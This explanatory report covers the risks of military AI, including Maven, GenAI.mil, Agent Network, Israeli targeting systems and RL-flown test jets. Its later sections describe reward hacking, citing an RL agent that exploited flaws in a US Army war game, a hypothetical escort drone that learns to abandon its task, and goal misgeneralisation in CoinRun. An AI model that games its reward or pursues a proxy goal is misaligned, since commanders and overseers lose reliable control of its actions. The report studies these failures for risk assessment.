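# The risks of military AI built on reinforcement learning and foundation models

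## What is being compared, and what does risk mean here?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in drone video, translating intercepted speech, flying an aircraft or drafting a plan. The best documented programme is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Maven's first models did only that. Its present product, the Maven Smart System, also contains large language models, which are general-purpose programs that read and write text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the system in July 2026 as in use at US command headquarters around the globe. The US Air Force has also let software that learned in a simulator fly a fighter jet.

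All of these are called AI, so the label is a poor guide to their risks. Software that detects trucks and software that drafts orders fail in different ways, and a person who can spot one kind of mistake may be unable to spot the other.

### Kinds of system

Older military software follows rules that a programmer wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, where the same inputs always produce the same answer. Machine learning replaces the written rule with one fitted to data. In its most common form, supervised learning, developers collect examples paired with the right answer, such as a picture with the label "truck", and adjust the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels.

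A *narrow system* is a model trained for one fixed task. Maven's image detectors are a military example. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes them as convolutional neural networks, a type of model that detects small patterns such as edges and combines them into larger ones such as wheels or hulls. Their output is a box on the screen labelled with a class of object. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) mentions an even narrower tool that uses an image to work out which areas an observer at a given point, such as a sniper, can see.

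*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does not use labels. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards the actions that earned more. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Formally, training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a whole run of actions, so a move that lowers the reward now can still be right if it leads to more later. A policy early in training crashes often, so most of the practice happens in simulators. Fortune (2024) reported that the software for the US Air Force's experimental Vista jet learns on millions of data points in a simulator and then flies the real aircraft, and that the flight data go back into the simulator for more training. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note that NATO's Science and Technology Office also has a research team studying whether RL could support commanders'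 decisions.

A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many different tasks. It learns general patterns that users can apply to purposes its developers never listed, unlike a narrow model trained only to recognise images or predict a price. In a Chinese military example from Mishra and colleagues, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek foundation model to generate combat simulations.

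After its initial training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is one way developers train it to do so. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The reward is therefore an estimate of human approval. Anthropic has used RLHF to train Claude, which GZERO Media (2026) named among the language models used in Maven.

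*Transfer learning* means reusing what a model learned on one body of data for another task, usually with further training. That training is called *fine-tuning* when it uses a smaller, more specific set of data. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery, told SpaceNews that it plans to fine-tune commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Google on its own imagery data and reports.

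An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, vehicles or other software. Hivemind, from the American company Shield AI, coordinates drone swarms. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists it as deployed. Agents can also run on language models. Probasco and colleagues describe sales demonstrations of a "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, drafts courses of action (worked-out options for carrying out a mission) and sends digital commands to an uncrewed vehicle. A chatbot that only drafts the plan is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when somebody connects it to the vehicle.

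These terms describe different aspects of a system, so one product can fall under several of them. "Narrow" and "foundation" describe how many tasks a model serves. RL, RLHF and transfer learning are ways of training a model. "Agent" describes what a system's owners allow it to do. Maven already combines vision models with language models. An uncrewed aircraft could go further by combining a detector that finds missile launchers, a foundation model that turns an officer's spoken order into a list of tasks, and an RL policy that flies the aircraft. The detector would keep any weaknesses it had on its own. If it missed a launcher, the foundation model would have no information about it and would plan as if it weren't there.

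### Risk as expected harm

Operational risk, in the sense used here, is the expected harm from failures of a system in actual military use, including failures that an enemy causes. It breaks down into four factors:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of times a force uses the system in some period, and p is the chance that any one use fails, so N × p is the expected number of failures. People or other software catch a share c of these failures before they take effect. The remaining share, 1 − c, gets through, and each of those failures does harm s on average. One use might be one object in one frame of video for a detector, or one question for a language model, so the two can be compared only after converting both to a common unit, such as one proposed target.

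A change of technology can push the four factors in different directions. It can raise N, for example. An NGA official told Katrina Manson (*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, 2026) that computer vision increased the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models inside the Maven platform then increased it to 5,000. These figures are capacities, not counts of strikes, and GZERO Media makes the weaker claim that the system processes that many targets. A new model may also lower p on an old task because it is better at it, while the force gives it new tasks for which nobody knows p. The new failures may also differ from the old ones. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think-tank IAPS, warns that decision aids built widely on the most advanced models could have failure modes "qualitatively distinct from conventional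 software defects", based on behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments.

The speed that raised N may also change c, the share of failures caught. The US military maintains that its commanders always make the final call, but Manson told GZERO Media that the process underneath those calls now runs so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Small changes in c can matter a lot because the share of failures that gets through is 1 − c. If reviewers who used to catch 90% of failures now catch 80%, that share doubles from 10% to 20%.

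The value of s depends less on the model than on the system it is connected to. In 2017, an incorrect detection box on a Maven screen briefly irritated an analyst. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Maven Smart System applies vision models to help soldiers choose targets and then sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval. The same error can now lead to a strike.

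The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show whether errors cluster. Units that run the same model share its faults, so a bad update can produce a *common-mode failure*, in which the same fault appears at once in many systems because they share a component. A thousand errors spread over a year and a thousand errors in one morning have the same N × p. But they probably differ in s, and also in c, because reviewers have limited time in one morning.

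It also counts only harm from failures. The total leaves out the harm done when a system correctly finds a target that nobody should have struck, and it doesn't subtract the harm from mistakes that a system prevents. Supporters of military AI would object to the second omission, with some justice. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, without any assistance from Maven, a member of the Maven team argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, recounts the argument. Nobody can test it, but soldiers working without AI also have their own values of N, p, c and s, and a fair assessment of any system has to compare its total with theirs.

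### How narrow systems fail

The two basic mistakes a detector can make are missing a target and raising a false alarm over something else, such as a rock, a civilian lorry or a decoy. Decoys fool detectors for much the same reason they fool people. An inflatable tank has the outline of a tank, and detectors and people both rely heavily on outline when looking from the air.

Many of these mistakes come from *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A rule fitted to one set of examples may not hold for another. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston and might do poorly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks quite different. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that conditions also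 shift over time, as a long war changes the surroundings a system was trained on and armies change their uniforms. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a developer may train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but then repeatedly tune it against trials in temperate Europe, until it performs worse in the tropics than the original training data would suggest.

Weather and darkness are the most familiar shifts, and civilian researchers have measured their effects on detectors broadly like those that armed forces use. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) took road-scene detectors trained on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain and snow and at night. It used a standard score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, and that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Fog made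 little difference, but one detector's score fell by about 25% in rain, 23% in snow and 53% at night.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reached a different result on fog. It tested the detection of small drones on pairs of artificial images that showed the same scene in clear and bad weather, so only the weather could explain a change. Snow raised the share of drones missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7. Presumably fog hides a distant drone more than it hides a car on a road, and if so, there is no general weather penalty that a military buyer could apply. The more useful finding may be that the detectors missed more drones in snow and fog, while the share of their detections that were false hardly changed.

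Quiet failures are hard for reviewers to catch. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that look for people from the air in search and rescue. In good conditions, every model found more than 74% of the people present (a recall above 0.74). When the researchers cut the exposure by 4.5 stops, which leaves about one twenty-third of the light, no model found anyone. An operator watching a night feed with no boxes on it cannot tell whether the hillside is empty or the detector has failed. In the formula, p has risen to 1 for every person on the ground, while c has dropped towards zero because a reviewer can reject a wrong box much more easily than notice a missing one.

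A model's own confidence score is not much of a safeguard either. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recogniser that did well under perfect conditions but very badly when they changed slightly. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, its true accuracy was closer to 25%. Military Times later quoted Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." A unit that checked only low-confidence detections to save time would have missed most of those errors.

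### The record of Maven's early detectors

Maven's developers encountered distribution shift in their first week in the field. They had trained their models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, and in December 2017 they ran them on video from a small ScanEagle drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the models correctly identified about 60% of objects at first, and about 80% after about eight days and six software updates. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, attributed the weak start to the scenery, which had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in the training videos.

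Kraus gives a less flattering account, drawn from Manson's interviews, in which Maven was first deployed to Somalia, where the special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong. The two accounts seem to conflict, but they may describe different deployments, since Government Executive placed the trial at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. "80% of objects identified correctly" also need not be the same measure as "more than half of detections wrong". A detector that marks nearly everything can identify most real vehicles correctly even if most of its detections are false alarms. It also matters that the 80% figure comes from officials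 presenting their own project a few weeks after its debut.

The best-known comparison with people came later, in a Bloomberg report of February 2024, cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been experimenting with Maven. Human analysts there could identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Maven, which dropped to 30% on a cloudy or snowy day. These figures cover only tanks in one unit's trials. Nadibaidze and colleagues give no figure for the analysts in snow, who presumably also did worse than 84%. The figures therefore show how Maven compared with the analysts in good weather, and how much its own accuracy dropped in bad weather, but not how far behind the analysts it was then.

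These figures are old. In May 2024 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, claimed that the agency's models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Nadibaidze and colleagues report the claim but give no test figures to compare with the older ones. The claim is plausible, given how much image recognition in general has improved, but the older figures are still the most specific ones publicly available.

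### Why these failures were comparatively easy to measure

Such numbers can be measured because a detector has one task, and for each object in an image its answer is right or wrong. Maven also had labelled answers, because thousands of people helped label and catalogue its data. The usual procedure, which Colijn and Podar describe, is to split the labelled data at random, train the model on one part, run it on the other and count the mistakes. The margin of error can also be calculated. If a model's true accuracy is 60% and the test holds 1,000 independent images, the measured score will be within about three points of that figure 19 times in 20.

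The model also stayed fixed between updates, so the same frame produced the same boxes each time, and a test result remained valid until the developers changed something. After each of those six updates in December 2017, they could in principle have rerun the old footage to see what had improved. Probasco and colleagues argue more generally that a more clearly defined scope makes it easier to ensure that a tool works within that scope, and makes people less likely to use it for untested purposes.

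A random split guarantees that the test images resemble the training images, so the score estimates p only for familiar conditions, not for a new country or a dark night. *AegisBench*'s results of 74% and zero are both correct for the same models, but the paper objects that developers usually publish only the first kind. For a narrow system, though, the remedy is clear. Someone has to collect and label images from the new conditions, count again, and retrain the system if the count is bad. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve its performance across different kinds of weather.

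## Which of these systems do armed forces use?

US forces still use object detectors, but they now also use foundation models for office work throughout the defence department and for intelligence and planning inside the Maven Smart System. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a programme of software agents that would watch intelligence feeds and offer commanders targeting options, though there is no public evidence yet that any command relies on it. Policies learned by RL have flown fighter jets, but only in tests. Much less is public about forces outside the United States, and most of the systems they are confirmed to use are narrow.

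The table gives the position in late 2026. "Fielded" means that units use the system in ordinary work or in combat.

| System | Kind of AI | Task | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (US) | Foundation models | Unclassified office work | Fielded since December 2025 | The person using the answer |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Narrow detectors and foundation models | Intelligence, planning, targeting | Fielded, used against Iran in 2026 | Commanders approve strikes |
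| Agent Network (US) | Agents | Options for commanders | Launched June 2026, no confirmed operational use | Commanders |
| Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | Narrow systems | Proposing targets | Fielded in Gaza | Officers approve strikes |
| Arabic language model (Israel) | Foundation model | Intelligence analysis | In training in late 2024, use unconfirmed | Analysts |
| Drone guidance modules (Ukraine) | Narrow image tracking | Last stretch of an attack | Fielded | The operator picks the target |
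| Vista (US) and Gripen E (Sweden) test jets | RL policies | Air combat manoeuvres | Flight tests | A pilot on board can take over |

The risk depends at least as much on the task as on the kind of AI. A wrong figure in a travel claim takes somebody an afternoon to fix. A wrong summary of an intercepted call may mislead an analyst, who usually has other reports to compare it with. A wrong entry on a target list can kill people, though an officer still has to approve the strike. If a policy flying an aircraft makes a bad move, the move takes effect before anyone could review it.

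### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a portal through which US service members, defence civilians and contractors use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three may handle sensitive but unclassified data. The ChatGPT version is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and for repetitive tasks such as filling in travel forms.

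A system can enter use months after it is announced. OpenAI published *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on 9 February 2026, almost seven months before staff could log on to the product.

The number of users has grown fast. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported these figures and added that some 80,000 had used it when the present administration took office. A day or so later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that weekly figure to a top defence official. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so at least one of these figures is imprecise or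 out of date.

It is also unclear how much of this use involves agents. In March 2026 the Pentagon said that Google's Gemini agents would automate routine jobs on unclassified networks (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). Harper mentions a later official claim that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. But one official who uses the portal complained in September that it did not allow building agents or connecting the model to an inbox (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Access may differ between offices, or many of the 100,000 may be saved instructions for a chatbot rather than agents in the sense used here.

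Most errors on such a portal should do little harm, but some will have effects outside the office. Another official told Vincent that staff had been ordered to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, and those products could include supply estimates as well as memos. Mazol also said that the department would put frontier models, the most capable available, on its secret and top-secret networks. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, warns that AI tools become normalised as they spread through both office software and mission systems. If so, people who come to trust AI with travel forms may also trust it in work where mistakes do far more harm.

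### What the Maven Smart System contains

"Maven" now refers to a whole Pentagon programme, including the target detectors. The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the software platform that combines the detectors' output with other data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

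In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a detector draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite video. The user selects the target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a recommendation algorithm ranks them. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen, and none of these steps requires a language model.

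A separate layer of Palantir software adds language models. CSIS lists a tool for analysing uploaded documents, another that provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and a third for building functions that run on language models. There is also a library of rules on what intelligence the United States may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

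In that last use, if a detector mistakes farm lorries for launchers, a language model may turn the error into a fluent paragraph about an enemy build-up, and an officer who reads the paragraph has no yellow box to check. It is hard to say how often units use Maven in this way, because much of the public description comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, including a 2023 demonstration of features that were still planned. These show what the tools are for, but not how much units use them.

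The model behind these tools has also changed. Palantir brought Anthropic's Claude to classified networks in a partnership announced in November 2024, and Claude supplied Maven's language functions until the Pentagon removed it because of a dispute over limits on its use. SOFX's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks* (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the department cleared eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for its most sensitive networks. Clearance alone doesn't put a company's model into Maven, but in September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago", and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster.

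In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) described the switch as recent. The accounts are compatible if Maven moved first and other classified systems followed, which would fit Michael's September estimate that the whole migration was about 90% complete. Nobody has published the date when Maven's users stopped getting answers from Claude, so outsiders can't always tell which model was used for a given piece of work.

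Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, because that model might fall behind its rivals. Using several also limits common-mode failure, since a fault in one need not appear in the others. But when the model changes, the failure rate p can change too, even if the interface looks the same. A user who has learned where Claude tends to go wrong has to learn this again for Grok. Further changes are likely, because the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticise this rule as too fast for proper evaluation.

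### How far Maven has spread

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate would give about 50,000 users in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 in September, which may be a little high.

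The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and some NATO allies all use the Maven Smart System. On 1 October 2026 the US Marine Corps extended accounts to personnel at every level of the commands it had listed, with access to unclassified, secret and top-secret versions, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent line in the defence budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

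The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that the platform had also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Using one platform saves analysts much copying from one screen to another. It also removes some accidental protection, because separate systems seldom fail together, and an analyst who moved a detection across by hand had a chance to check it.

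Outsiders now know less about who is responsible for Maven. The Pentagon's AI office, which oversees it, recently became the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order that changed the official term for AI but not the technology. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website lists only two leaders and that spokespeople would not confirm in November who directs Maven.

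### The war with Iran

The 2026 air campaign against Iran is the largest known use of a system that contains foundation models. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The capacity in Manson's account is 5,000 a day, so something other than the software must have limited the pace, possibly the supply of aircraft and munitions or the time people needed to approve strikes.

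Claude's contribution is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on a Washington Post report, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets for the opening day. But a source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that the model mostly sifted and summarised intelligence reports while people ran the targeting. The source is anonymous, but the account fits what language models do well, and Anthropic's terms at the time required humans to make targeting decisions.

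The two descriptions may also differ less than they seem to, because a summary that leaves out a report of civilians living in a building affects the target list even if a person draws up the list.

Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that defence users went through 20 billion tokens a day during the campaign. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, and 20 billion of them make up roughly 15 billion English words. That implies very heavy use of language models, but the figure doesn't show how much of it was for targeting rather than tasks such as scheduling fuel.

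Language models do not account for all of the speed of targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claude was not available on classified networks until after those exercises, so it did not contribute to the reduction in staff.

No one can calculate an error rate from the public record. The White House claimed that every target was legitimate, while critics blamed civilian deaths on over-reliance on AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* outlines this dispute, in which the best-known case is the strike on a school in Minab. From the campaign, we have a fair idea of N in the risk formula but know almost nothing about p or c.

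### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

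An analyst using a chatbot inside Maven decides what to look into, whereas the agents choose which developments to raise without being asked. If they pass over an important one, nothing appears on the screen to alert the analyst.

The Pentagon said in its press release that it had "launched" Agent Network, but it also promised testing "throughout development and fielding". The network is one of seven priority projects that were due to give first demonstrations in July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. On that evidence, Agent Network is still in development, and nobody outside the programme can tell how well it works.

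*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Defense One, 2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official outside the programme, who said that many offices were starting to deploy other agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, offers little help because, as IAPS points out, it covers weapons that act with full or partial autonomy but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

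### Israel, China, Ukraine and Europe

Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems often cited in discussions of foundation models in war, are narrow systems that each do one job, not foundation models. Press reports describe Gospel as proposing buildings to strike and Lavender as rating people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, although the Israeli army has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Tech Brew repeats a former Israeli chief of staff's claim that one target-generating system could produce around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. If that is right, a narrow system raised the rate of proposed targets about 700-fold, which could overload the people who check them even without a language model.

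In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Arabic calls and messages, many of them between Palestinians. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had begun to use it. An analyst could ask such a model open-ended questions about the people whose conversations it was trained on. Answers to such questions are harder to check than the output of software that draws boxes around objects in an image.

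The evidence for China consists mainly of research and purchasing notices, including the combat simulations built on DeepSeek. Reuters also reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had fine-tuned Meta's Llama model to answer military questions, and in 2025 that military tenders mentioned DeepSeek. These reports show that Chinese forces want such systems, but not which units have them.

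Ukraine's best-documented use of AI is in small guidance modules that keep an explosive drone on course in the last part of an attack, when jamming often cuts the operator's link. The operator picks a target on the video feed, and the software follows that patch of the image. A mistake can send the drone into the wrong vehicle, and the operator can't correct it once the link is gone.

European forces are buying general platforms and testing their own. In 2025, NATO acquired a version of Maven for its operational headquarters, and the British Army tested Asgard, a network that links sensors, targeting software and weapons, in Estonia. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, the French developer of language models. Such an agreement gives a ministry access to models but is little evidence that soldiers use them for anything beyond paperwork.

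### How far reinforcement learning has reached service

Armed forces already use RL indirectly when officers use ChatGPT on military networks, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic used RLHF to train their chatbots. These models produce text, however, and a person or another program has to act on it.

RL policies that control vehicles directly are at an earlier stage. The US Air Force has flown its Vista aircraft with them, and in 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Helsing's Centaur software fly a Gripen E fighter through practice engagements beyond visual range. Both aircraft carried a pilot who could take over. These were test flights and don't show that any air force has put such a policy into an operational squadron.

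The autonomous drones that armed forces now buy may work differently from these aircraft. Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, also worked on software for Vista, but that doesn't mean a learned policy flies every drone that carries Hivemind. Autonomy software usually combines several methods. A vision model may find obstacles, a hand-written planner may choose the route, and a conventional autopilot may hold the aircraft steady. Manufacturers seldom disclose which of these functions, if any, use RL, and they have commercial and military reasons not to.

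The missing detail matters for judging the risk. Engineers can read a hand-written rule for avoiding a collision and look for cases it doesn't cover. They can check a learned policy only by putting the aircraft in many situations, mostly simulated, and watching what it does.

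## How do systems trained by reinforcement learning go wrong?

A learned policy can fail because its reward left out something the commander wanted, because it learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward, or because the real world differs from the simulator it trained in. Most evidence of the first two failures comes from simulators and video games. Flight tests have mainly examined how well policies trained in a simulator work on a real aircraft.

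### How the training works

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in unusual detail how Lockheed Martin trained neural networks, called *policies*, to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight. Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator gives the policy the *state*, a list of numbers that includes the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. The policy turns the state into an *action*, which here means settings for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator works out where the aircraft go next and returns the new state and a *reward*, a number that is higher if things went well. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the loop starts again. Lockheed trained its policies this way for up to a month, against thirty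 different opponents and copies of themselves.

The total that training tries to maximise is the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E means the average over all chance outcomes, such as the opponent's moves. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

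Lockheed set the discount factor, γ, at 0.99 per step. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. The team also trained a higher-level policy that chose among three lower-level ones only ten times a second, so a reward ten seconds away still counted for about 37% of its value. The discount factor and the number of decisions per second therefore determine how far ahead a policy learns to plan.

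What a commander wants enters the formula only through the reward. The aircraft normally carries only the finished policy, without a running score to show that something has gone wrong.

### When the reward leaves something out

Even when training works correctly, a system can learn to abandon its task if its developers reward the task too little. In a hypothetical example, a drone has to escort a transport aircraft, and its developers give it 100 points for surviving and 20 for completing the task. If it stays with the transport, it has a 70% chance of achieving both and otherwise gets nothing. If it leaves, it has a 95% chance of surviving but cannot complete the task. Staying earns an average of 0.7 × (100 + 20) = 84 points and leaving earns 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the drone learns to leave the transport.

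Raising the task reward to 40 fixes this, because staying then scores 98. The table shows the results for other chances of success. Its last column gives the lowest chance at which staying scores at least as well as leaving.

| Reward for the task | Average score for staying | Average score for leaving | Lowest chance at which staying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84 | 95 | 79% |
| 40 | 98 | 95 | 68% |
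| 400 | 350 | 95 | 19% |

A reward of 40 is a fragile fix. If the simulator set the chance of success at 67% instead of 70%, training would again produce a drone that leaves. Discounting could have the same effect if a drone that leaves gets home sooner and so collects its survival points earlier. A reward of 400 leaves plenty of margin, but the drone will then stay even when it has only a one-in-five chance of surviving, which the commander may not want either. The right reward depends on how many drones the commander would give up to save a transport, which officers don't usually express in points.

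Rewarding only the final result would avoid these trade-offs, but it can make learning difficult. In Lockheed's dogfight, the simulator's own reward was for damage to the opponent, which a policy could inflict only by pointing its nose almost exactly at the other aircraft from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. An untrained policy hardly ever gets into that position, so it may never receive a reward to learn from. The developers therefore added smaller rewards and penalties to encourage things that usually help, such as getting behind the opponent. This is called reward shaping, and it worked. A version of the top policy that learned only from gun positions won 91 more fights than it lost, out of 300. The version that Lockheed entered in the competition, whose reward also had terms for pointing at the opponent and staying high enough, won 134 more than it lost.

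Designers may also leave something out each time they add a term to the reward. To get two of the lower policies to attack from every side, including head on, the team dropped the terms that depended on being behind the opponent. The policies learned to do this, and it worked well in the simulator. In a real aircraft, a head-on gun attack risks a collision, and the reward for these policies had no penalty for flying too close.

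A safety term that works for each policy may not keep the combined system safe. All three lower policies had learned to stay above the minimum altitude, but switching between them could still take the aircraft too low, so Pope and colleagues also penalised low flying when they trained the policy that chose among them.

Air combat researchers are still filling such gaps. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), which summarises a doctoral thesis, reports that a reward given to the whole team produced cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. It lists adding the probability of a kill to the reward as future work. Until that is added, the reward does not directly favour shots that are likely to destroy their target.

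A policy can also earn a high score in a way its developers did not anticipate. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws in a reward to score highly without achieving the intended objective. An RL agent that learned to plan battles in a US Army war game, over hundreds of thousands of simulated fights, also found and exploited weaknesses in the game's software. This helped the people maintaining the game, who could fix the weaknesses, but a commander could have mistaken a plan that relied on them for good tactics.

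RLHF spares developers from writing every term by hand, but its reward is only as good as the estimate of human approval behind it.

### When the policy learns a different goal

A policy may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, because pursuing any of several goals can earn the same reward in training. If those goals require different actions under new conditions, the policy may competently pursue the wrong one. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

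*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates one such failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character generally ignored it and carried on to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Reaching the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so training did not favour one goal over the other.

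Things other than position could also mislead a policy. One policy, trained to find a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the policy still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys earned nothing and collecting them took extra time.

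The same thing could happen to the escort drone even after its developers had corrected the reward. Suppose that in every simulated mission the transport flew straight home. A drone that learned to stay with the transport would score the same as one that learned to take the direct route home. If a real transport turned aside to avoid a storm, the drone might fly home without it. Changing the reward again would not have prevented this, because the reward was already correct.

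When a policy can't cope in new conditions, it tends to crash or get stuck, which people notice, but a policy with the wrong goal still flies well and gives observers less warning. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second kind of failure could be more dangerous, because the policy uses all the skill it learned to pursue the wrong goal.

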